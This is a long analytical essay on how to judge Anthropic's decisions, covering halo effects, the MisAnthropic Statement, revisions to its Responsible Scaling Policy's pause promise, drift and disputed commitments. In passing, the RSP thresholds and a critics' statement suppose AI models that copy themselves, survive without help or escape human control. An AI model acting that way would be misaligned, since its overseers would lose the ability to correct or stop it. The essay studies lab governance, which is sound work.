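In July 2026, Anthropic declined to sign an open letter in favour of a permissive policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and hundreds of other companies signed it. Anthropic gave public safety as its reason for declining. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* suggests that the real motives "may be considerably more self-serving", and supports this by complaining that the company should do more about job losses, data centres and the scanning of books.

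None of those complaints bears on whether signing the letter would have been better than not signing it. The magazine does address that question when it points out that Anthropic's own safeguards get in the way of security researchers, who need open models for their tests. But this would be an equally good reason for Google or any other company to sign. Suspicion of Anthropic doesn't strengthen the argument, though it may make readers more willing to accept it.

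Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, a term from Edward Thorndike. In 1920 he noticed that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality, such as physique, tended to rate his intelligence and character highly too. In the best-known experiment, described in *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 undergraduates one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one film and cold in the other. The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were much the same in both.

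Students who saw the warm teacher tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and students who saw the cold one tended to find them irritating. They did not realise that their general opinion of him had influenced these ratings. Those who saw the cold teacher even thought his accent and manner had made them like him less. Likewise, someone who already distrusts Anthropic may sincerely cite the Mythos delay as a reason for the distrust, when the delay looks suspicious to them because of that distrust.

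Later studies found something similar in ratings of groups and companies. In a 1975 experiment by Barry Staw, groups of students estimated a company's future sales and earnings from its accounts. Staw then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered better communication and more motivation. Brad Brown and Susan Perry showed in 1994 that the ratings behind *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies, which cover matters as different as product quality and social responsibility, largely reflected past financial results. That is weaker evidence, since profitable companies may really make better products.

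The study most relevant to AI labs concerns prosecutors. Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich found that, among American companies that had paid bribes abroad, those with better records of social responsibility paid fines about $2 million lower. The difference was about 40 per cent as large as the benefit of cooperating with the investigation. They found no sign that the responsible companies' bribes were less serious or that these companies cooperated more. This is a correlation, but it suggests that even professionals whose job is to judge one act may be influenced by the company's general reputation.

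Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair (2015) found that people thought a company's products worked better if they heard that it gave to charity, even when they could try the products themselves. This halo effect shrank when people thought the company gave out of self-interest. That may be why arguments about Anthropic so often turn to whether it is sincere, although its sincerity doesn't change how many software flaws its partners repaired.

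When little is known about an act, a general opinion of the company, based on what it has done before, is reasonable evidence. The mistake is to use that opinion to interpret the act and then count the act as further support for the opinion. Suppose two observers watch a lab make five ambiguous decisions, each equally likely from a sincere lab and an insincere one. The decisions should not change either observer's confidence. But one starts 60 per cent confident that the lab is sincere, and so reads each decision as favouring sincerity by three to two. The other starts at 40 per cent and reads each as favouring insincerity by the same margin. The first observer's odds become 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11 to 1, which is a confidence of 92 per cent. The second ends at 8 per cent.

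Some of Anthropic's critics think it has benefited from a halo. In *AISN #86*, a newsletter published after the stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety complains that safety organisations have criticised the company relatively little. It attributes this partly to an assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. It also claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of the field, so people keep quiet for fear of losing money or jobs. That would be a different problem, because someone who keeps quiet out of fear may see the company quite clearly. It would call for independent funding rather than the closer look at each act that would correct a halo.

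A negative view of a lab can also bias judgments of its decisions, and that bias can later fade. awestover, a blogger who thinks it bad that Amodei is trying to build superintelligence, writes that he used to be too critical of Anthropic in particular. He is now glad that Amodei is open about the danger. He reasons that people who hold true beliefs but act inconsistently with them are better than people with false beliefs, and that punishing them for the inconsistency gives them a reason to go back to the false beliefs. Similarly, critics who condemn a lab equally whether or not it delays a dangerous model give it no reason to delay the next one.

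### A tally offered as proof

Amodei used his list to defend Anthropic's strategy, writing that he was proud of the company's record when he looked at the strategy as a whole. The mistake here is to treat a long list of good or bad decisions as proof of whether the company should exist.

Amodei chose decisions that were expensive for Anthropic. Their expense is decent evidence of sincerity but weak evidence of how much safer they made anyone. A company can lose a billion dollars on a precaution that prevents almost no harm, or publish a cheap method that makes every chatbot in the industry safer. To show that his list outweighs Calvin's, Amodei would have to estimate how much each item raised or lowered the risk, which neither man did.

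Even with good estimates, the two lists measure partly different things. Everything on Amodei's list is an effect of Anthropic's choices, while the first four items on Calvin's list are effects of Anthropic's presence. The chief executive of the careful newcomer in the earlier example could have written a list like Amodei's, with every entry accurate.

Calvin's list has the same weakness if someone offers it as proof that Anthropic should close. Chips, computing deals and automated research would appear on a list for any leading lab, so they can't show that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI. They count against its existence only if Anthropic increased such activity worldwide, and the list gives no evidence on that.

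### A defence that goes round in a circle

Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, an opinion column from September, accuses the company of "unfalsifiable circular logic". Anthropic had written in June that it would be good to slow down AI that improves itself, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The columnist asks why an explosion of machine intelligence would be safer for starting at Anthropic. Spelled out, the circle would go like this:

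1. Anthropic should be at the frontier, because it makes better decisions than its rivals.
2. To stay there, it has to release this model or automate this research.
3. The release or the research was therefore a good decision.
4. Anthropic's record of good decisions shows that it should be at the frontier.

The third step relies on the first, so it can't support it. Amodei's reply to Calvin came close to this circular reasoning. He said the items Calvin criticised followed from the strategy, and he defended the strategy by citing the company's record. But that record consisted mostly of decisions that can be defended without appealing to the strategy, such as the strict biology filters, and he did not count the computing deals among Anthropic's good deeds. The columnist is right about the danger of circularity but overstates it, because the premise that Anthropic behaves better than its rivals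 can be checked against decisions like the biology filters.

A crude count shows how much this circular reasoning can matter. Suppose a lab has made ten decisions. Six can be judged on their merits, and everyone agrees that four of these were good. The other four were releases whose only defence is that the lab had to stay ahead. A supporter of the lab counts all four releases as good and gets eight out of ten, while an opponent counts them as bad and gets four out of ten. Each then cites the result as evidence for the view that produced it. If they leave out the four releases, both get four out of six.

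### Praise read as endorsement, criticism read as a call to close

When Amodei announced in September that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in, Congressman Ted Lieu thanked him for his leadership on AI safety and called the plan "a good step forward". In the same message, reported in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Lieu warned that the plan would have limited effect if Anthropic could not control its models, and asked Amodei to certify that the company could turn them off. Anyone who took his thanks as an endorsement of Anthropic would overlook that warning and request.

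Two other members of Congress were harsher, but neither wanted to close a company. Ro Khanna, who thought Amodei's plan fell far short, called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, which would apply to every lab. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn from public use if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety. That is a severe verdict on one release, but OpenAI could withdraw the model and stay in business.

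The Center for AI Safety's newsletter comes close to the mistake. It notes that even people who protest against Anthropic's work on self-improving AI are reluctant to see the company "straightforwardly as a negative force", and it offers this as a sign of the halo. It may be one, but a protester can also consistently think that this work is dangerous, that Anthropic handled Mythos well, and that the company's overall effect is unclear.

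Anyone who reads every comment as a vote for or against Anthropic would struggle to classify Mowshowitz. In April, he wrote in *AI #163* that it was lucky for everyone that Anthropic had not released Mythos. In October, he described the company's handling of its bill as "quite bad" in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He had not changed sides in between, but was judging a different decision.

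People at Anthropic have some excuse for hearing criticism as hostility, since many former friends have become opponents. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. But a lab that treats every complaint as an attack on its existence will answer complaints about a letter by defending its mission, and may never fix the letter.

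### A label in place of a judgement

The MisAnthropic Statement, published the day before Anthropic's listing, is three sentences long. It says Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first despite warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It then accuses the company of using a safety brand to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

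The National reported that at least 80 prominent people signed at the start. The number later passed 1,000. Signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress under the name Beff Jezos. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) adds Nate Soares, who wants the United States and China to supervise the most advanced chips so that nobody can build superintelligence alone.

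The Center for AI Safety, which gave its reasons separately, objected to the February change to the RSP. It also accused Anthropic of resisting SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and of privately arguing that federal rules should override state ones. In its view, Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would constrain it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed, told The National that Anthropic warns of extinction in public while boasting to investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage. He urged people to think twice before buying the shares. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

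Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, argues that the wording is so vague that almost anyone could comfortably sign. The researcher Nathan Lambert declined to sign because he found the wording too strong. Both may be right, since a harsh label can still be vague about what the company should have done.

The complaint about lobbying combines opposite objections. The Center thinks Anthropic should have done more for SB 1047, while Verdon, whose movement wants fewer restrictions on AI, presumably thinks it did too much. Both can sign a sentence about "self-serving regulation", but they would give a legislator opposite answers about how Anthropic should treat the next bill. The statement also has no baseline for "not safe". If it means less safe than other labs, many of Anthropic's critics would disagree. If it means not safe enough to be building superintelligence,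 Soares would say the same of every lab, so the label doesn't single out Anthropic.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, accepts that the signatories disagree about almost everything, but argues that they agree Anthropic's talk of safety contradicts its race for more powerful systems. This is the best defence of the statement. Anthropic has used its own label to win customers and recruits, so it is fair for critics to respond with a different one. Investors who buy shares because they think "the safe AI company" is an established fact should know that many serious people dispute it. Hendrycks also told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign for fear of losing relationships or funding, so the list may understate the support.

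Some signatories also have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Hugging Face distributes open models whose makers would face the testing rules that Anthropic wants. These interests are a reason to look at the specific acts being labeled, though they don't make the criticism false. Someone who had read only the statement couldn't tell whether postponing the next training run to January was a good decision.

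### A check for the reader

Three questions catch most of these errors:

1. What is the baseline? Either the lab is there in both cases and only its choice differs, or the comparison is with a world without the lab.
2. What exactly should the lab have done instead? If the only answer is "not be at the frontier", the dispute is about existence.
3. Would the verdict hold if a rival had done the same thing?

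| Act | What the lab could have done instead | If OpenAI had done it | The dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter to Congress | Admit that the cause was unclear | Just as misleading | A decision |
| $500 billion of computing deals | Buy much less and fall behind | Anthropic's supporters would like it less | Existence |
| Refusing to sign the open-weight letter | Sign, or propose different wording | As good or bad as before, depending on how dangerous open models are | A decision |
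| Letting in outside evaluators | Wait until the law requires it | Just as good a step | A decision |

For the third question, only the name of the company should change. If the facts change too, the verdict may reasonably change. Anthropic's critics, for example, can fairly hold it to promises that OpenAI never made. But someone who approves of a release only because they trust Anthropic with the lead is using an existence-dependent defence.

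People who welcomed OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses could also ask themselves whether they would have called the same disclosure boasting if Anthropic had made it first.

A hostile verdict can pass this test. In *Anthropic Said Mythos Is "Too Dangerous to Release"*, the newsletter writer alimcforever argues that Anthropic should never have created Mythos, and that the next best choice was to destroy it rather than share it with JPMorgan Chase and others. The writer regards OpenAI as much the same kind of company, and would presumably say the same if OpenAI had built the model. So the writer opposes building such models, whoever builds them.

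The argument is weakest on the second question, because deletion helps only if no rival is close to a similar model. The writer argues that none was, because the United States restricts exports of the necessary chips. But export controls don't stop OpenAI or Google, which are American companies with plenty of chips, so anyone who prefers deletion needs a better reason to think the flaws would have stayed hidden.

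## What a run of decisions shows about the case for the lab

A lab's decisions can be evidence for or against the view that it should exist, but they cannot prove that it should. If Anthropic's founding premise is right, the company will make sacrifices its rivals would refuse to make. Outsiders can check this when a decision puts a lot of money or a competitive lead at stake.

### How much one decision should count

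Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a lab is restrained, meaning that it will give up money or its lead when safety requires it. Otherwise it is an ordinary lab, which behaves like its rivals. The lab then delays a release at great cost, and later drops a safety promise. After each event, the observer can revise that confidence with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if restrained ÷ chance if ordinary)

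| Invented event | Chance if restrained | Chance if ordinary | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% |
| Costly delay | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Dropped promise | 20% | 40% | ½ | 60% |

The delay raises even odds to 3 to 1, and the dropped promise cuts them to 1.5 to 1. The final odds are the same whichever event comes first.

A decision that hurts a lab is stronger evidence about it because an ordinary lab would be unlikely to make the same decision. If the delay had also brought a lot of publicity, perhaps half of ordinary labs would have done the same, and the observer's confidence would have risen only to about 55 per cent. Amodei was therefore right to fill his reply to Calvin with decisions that had hurt the company.

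The founding premise compares Anthropic with other labs, so the other labs' conduct is evidence too. When OpenAI cancels a release or publishes figures that help its competitors, the gap between the two companies looks smaller, and so does the benefit of having Anthropic in OpenAI's place. But if OpenAI was partly following Anthropic's example, the same event also supports the argument that Anthropic can start a race to the top.

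An observer who was certain of a lab's character would still not know its presence effect. In the earlier example of founders who might break their promises, founding the lab was worthwhile only if they were more than 60 per cent likely to keep them, so the dropped promise in the table lowers the observer's estimate to the break-even point. But in another example, a careful newcomer made the world more dangerous despite its restraint. The observer would also have to find out which example the lab resembled.

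### What Anthropic promised about pausing

A commitment with a long written history is the best test of this kind of reasoning. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for handling dangerous germs. Claude was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Each higher level required stricter protection against theft before a model was trained and against misuse before it was released.

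Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready. It also limited its reasons for lowering a model's level. It might do so if society's defences improved, for example, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. The company wanted this limit to help avoid a "race to the bottom".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the 2023 policy had an exception allowing Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made the exception much wider. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

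Anthropic did not present the promise as conditional. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, the company described its rules as ones it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable aspect. In May 2025 it still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

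Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models are now recommendations to the industry. The changes to the promise look like this:

| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | What happens if rivals do not |
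|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | The same | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | When it clearly leads, or when all comparable rivals have strong safeguards | It makes no promise |

The remaining promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has a significant lead with such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it loses the lead.

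In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself against them, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses internally. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are as dangerous as its own, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An update in April clarified that the company might pause in other cases too. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, but did not promise to.

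### Was dropping the promise a good decision?

Anthropic's official reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This defence of the decision depends on the case for the lab's existence.

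Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave further reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The old rules seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's products so much that the effect would be the same. He expected that a unilateral pause in the present political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

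He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If admitting that a model was dangerous would force Anthropic to stop, its staff had a reason to conclude that it was not. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic should exist, because even someone who wants the company to close has an interest in its being honest about what it has built.

Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and either honoured it or used the exception when the time came. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing in a personal capacity, thought that using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an open retreat to a promise that the company would not honour. Karnofsky leaned against waiting to use the exception, but did not think it would obviously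 have been wrong.

The disagreement is about how likely the old promise was to make Anthropic pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance was 1 in 10 and that a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Dropping the promise then adds 0.1 points of risk. If franker reporting cuts the risk by only 0.06 points, the change was a mistake. If the chance of a pause was 1 in 20, dropping the promise adds only 0.05 points, and the change was slightly beneficial. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is one reason the change worried them less than it worried others.

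They also pointed out a better option: Anthropic could have admitted that the old promise was unworkable and replaced it with firmer ones it could keep. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Instead, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and has to bring in an outside reviewer only for a highly capable model whose report it has heavily redacted. Karnofsky agreed that the threshold for outside review should ideally be lower, and attributed its current level partly to lack of time. Dropping the promise was probably better than keeping it and breaking it later, but worse than replacing it with firmer promises that same month.

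The decision also affects other labs. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. Williams and Freund worried that some of these companies would now weaken their promises without adding the new reports. They added that if strong rules for everyone are the only solution, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for them.

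### What the change says about the company

Anthropic's change to its rule on pausing should count as weaker evidence than an actual refusal to pause. The company wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless rivals carried on. So nobody has seen what it would have done if the old rule had required it to stop.

Anthropic did carry out a demanding part of the old policy. It brought in level 3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people trying to extract help with biological and chemical weapons, because the work required cooperation from many busy teams with other priorities. Anthropic kept its promise for the level it reached but withdrew it for higher levels.

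Critics think the withdrawal is more damaging than that. One replied to Karnofsky that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said that people had chosen careers because of it. They expected Anthropic to revise the details, but not to remove the rule that it would stop. In the version of his post on another forum, Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to think the policy was a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had always expected it to change a great deal.

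These positions correspond to different likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. If a restrained lab would be just as likely as an ordinary one to drop an unworkable rule, the ratio is 1, and an observer who was 75 per cent confident that the lab is restrained should stay at 75 per cent. If an ordinary lab was five times as likely to make the change, the observer's confidence should fall to about 38 per cent. A ratio of one half seems fair, because a restrained lab could well have concluded that the rule was unworkable, but a lab under commercial pressure had the same reason to drop it and other reasons too.

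Anthropic made the change openly, which is a point in its favour. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". A restrained lab is more likely to announce a retreat in advance than to wait until it has a valuable model ready to sell.

Another reply to Karnofsky challenges the founding premise. He and Anthropic describe the danger as careful developers slowing down while careless ones rush ahead. The reader objected that a company counts as careful only because of what it does, so a careful lab that keeps up with a careless one by moving just as fast can no longer reasonably be called careful. This is a strong objection to anyone who treats Anthropic's good character as settled and uses it to excuse whatever is needed to keep up. It is weaker against Anthropic's conduct as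 a whole, because a lab can match its rivals' speed and still take better precautions against misuse.

The evidence since February is mixed. In the autumn, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks although no published rule required it to, so the new policy did not mean that the company would never slow down. But its customers, rivals and regulators could not have known about the delay in advance, as a promise is meant to let them. After February, an observer should rely less on Anthropic's promises to predict what it will do, but should give as much weight as before to the sacrifices it actually makes.

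### Drift

A lab can also drift, changing course without making a clearly bad decision. Each step is defensible given the one before it, but the lab ends up in a position nobody chose.

Suppose that each year a lab can take a step that adds 0.3 points of risk. Its leaders estimate that refusing would add 0.4, because a worse company would take the lead, so they go ahead. After four years they have added 1.2 points, which the founders might have rejected if anyone had proposed it at the start. Each estimate may have been right. But the lab's earlier steps may have caused some of the danger from rivals by making them hurry. Leaders who compare each step only with their current position will not count that part.

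Zarkesh describes something like this in his letter to former colleagues. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capabilities research, the work that makes models more powerful. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He thinks safety policies gave way to competitive pressure along the way, and gives the promise to pause as an example.

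Zarkesh offers an explanation for why nobody stopped it. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the other companies that might lead. The more charitably it views them, the harder its own speed is to defend, so it has an incentive to think badly of them. Its staff have a similar incentive, because many of them see themselves as altruists and would find it very painful to conclude that their work had done harm. Zarkesh includes himself, and did not see how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left and talked to hundreds of people outside the company, including employees of other labs.

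He gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators, moving many researchers to safety work and delaying its training run. Yet he finds the company's overall effect on the world hard to justify. He believes it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. He also blames it for helping Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's answers). He worries more that its hostile view of competitors and of China has made national and international agreements harder to reach.

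Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, and that the case for its existence no longer has to rest on a low opinion of its rivals. He argues that to use that position, Anthropic would have to trust its rivals enough to accept limits that might make it lose its lead. Backing a shared limit that does not favour Anthropic would be much better evidence about its character than taking another unilateral precaution.

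The public record partly supports his account. He joined in October 2024, so he did not see the earlier stages himself. If the founders doubted whether to do capabilities research at all, they did not show it in public. When they announced the company, they invited people to combine safety research with building larger models. The middle stage is easier to confirm. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to stop safety-motivated research from accelerating the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave its research far behind the frontier. Today Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI development work, which is some evidence for the last stage. But Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic delayed its next model, which a company simply drifting towards more speed would not have done.

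### The dispute over Claude 3

The argument about whether Anthropic had left the middle stage began in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus. The company reported that the model beat its competitors on most of the usual tests and wrote that it would "push the boundaries of AI capabilities". Several people believed that Anthropic had promised not to do this.

Mikhail Samin, the critic who thinks that Anthropic's safety reputation draws in engineers who would not do such work elsewhere, has collected accounts of what people understood Anthropic's plans to be. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left a similar but more precise impression, that Anthropic would build models at or even beyond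 the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to release something better before catching up. Samin reports that another early investor understood the same thing.

When a critic raised this with employees at a social event, some replied, in effect, that it had never been an explicit commitment, only the company's working strategy at the time. No published document contains the promise. But several people independently remember similar assurances, so Amodei probably gave that impression, whether or not he meant it as a commitment. The explanations one commentator listed include listeners reading too much into his words, Amodei changing his mind without announcing it, and lying. The public evidence doesn't show which is correct. Under most of them, the commentator's advice to be more cautious about reassurances Amodei gives in private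 still holds.

Whether releasing Claude 3 was a good decision is a separate question. Some defenders said it had only a modest lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, so releasing it could hardly have accelerated the race much. Critics answered that competitors respond to the appearance of a lead, and that early users found the model noticeably better. Anthropic could have waited until a rival released something comparable. According to Gwern, that was its policy, so breaking it damaged trust even if the release itself changed little.

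In March 2024, according to Samin, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger explained that the company had moved from thinking carefully about when to release models to writing safety commitments and scaling only within them. One of Karnofsky's critics likewise recalled employees contrasting any vague assurance about the frontier with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that people should hold Anthropic to. Two years later, Anthropic removed the central part of that policy. Karnofsky reports that Hubinger considers one quotation that critics use against him a mischaracterisation. Still, the pattern fits the idea of drift, because the company defended one step by relying on a limit that it later removed.

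### Samin's case from broken commitments

Samin argued before the February change that Anthropic was untrustworthy, and that its staff should press for stronger governance or stop making its models more capable. Much of his argument is a list of promises that he says the company dropped or weakened:

- In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Samin says that the promise disappeared from later versions without an announcement, and the company's own list of changes does not mention it.
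- It also promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. According to Samin, it removed this in October 2024. Its list of changes records the decision only under March 2025.
- In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under level 3 protections, it decided that those protections need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Its explanation was that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from a few thieves.
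- Some departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. Anthropic gave up the practice in July 2024, after a critic made it public. A co-founder said that some of the agreements had been unclear, but Nanda said that his had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

The agreements are the most damaging, because they directly reduced what outsiders could learn about the company, and no competitor forced Anthropic to use them. The change concerning insiders has a reasonable explanation. The lost promise about finances matters more than it seems, because a company that has not planned for a pause will find it much harder to pause.

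Samin also answers the defence that the company was simply learning. If its leaders were honestly revising their views, he argues, some changes would tighten its commitments and others would loosen them, but the changes keep making Anthropic less responsible. Five loosenings in a row would have a 1 in 32 chance if honest revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, but the same pressures lie behind several of the changes, and a critic looking for broken promises will naturally leave out the others. Since he wrote, Anthropic has given the trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and Amodei has asked for governments to be able to block models. But most of the changes that concern stopping its own work loosened its commitments until the delay in the autumn of 2026.

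Defenders of Anthropic reply that its safety practices can become a standard only if it is a serious competitor, and that a company calling loudly for a pause would struggle to attract investors. One critic answered that it may not matter whether safety-minded people run a lab if they almost always have to make the same decisions as everyone else to stay in charge. Whether they do is a fair test of Anthropic's founding premise, and its expensive decisions in 2026, such as the Mythos delay, are the best evidence against the critic's view.

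Even if Samin is right about every broken promise, his list does not settle whether Anthropic should exist. He accepts that other frontier companies are worse, so his argument does not refute the claim that Anthropic behaves better than its rivals. His view that the company does harm rests much more on his belief that it speeds up a technology likely to cause extinction than on the broken promises. That belief is about the effect of Anthropic's presence, and it could be true even if the company had kept every promise.

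### Making the lab earn each step

One critic has proposed a way to judge from a lab's decisions whether it should exist. The critic thinks a lab like Anthropic ought to make substantial progress on technical safety, persuade people to take the danger more seriously, support good regulation and avoid speeding up the race much. A company that never pushed the frontier might have to close, so the critic would let Anthropic push it, provided that Anthropic justified each push with substantial progress on the other three aims.

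Suppose a new model would add 0.10 points of risk, and since the lab's last release, its safety work and support for new laws have cut risk by 0.06 points more than would have happened without the lab. The lab should wait to release the model until it has made up the remaining 0.04. Carrying the balance forward from one model to the next would also guard against drift, because each release would count towards a running total instead of being compared only with the last one.

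Nobody knows how much risk a paper on alignment removes, and a lab that assessed its own safety work would usually conclude that it had done enough to justify its next model. Outside evaluators could judge this more fairly, though they would still be guessing. The assessment should also exclude safety progress that other people would have made anyway.

Others think the proposal is too generous. One replied that a lab should not speed up a race unless it is very sure its safety research requires this, and put the chance that it does at less than half. The same person guessed that a lab whose model was about 25 per cent worse than the best would not make much less money, and that if Anthropic really could not survive without pushing the frontier, its closure would probably be good.

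Anthropic is ready to postpone its next training run again if its safety progress falls short. This is a rough version of the idea, but the company will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.
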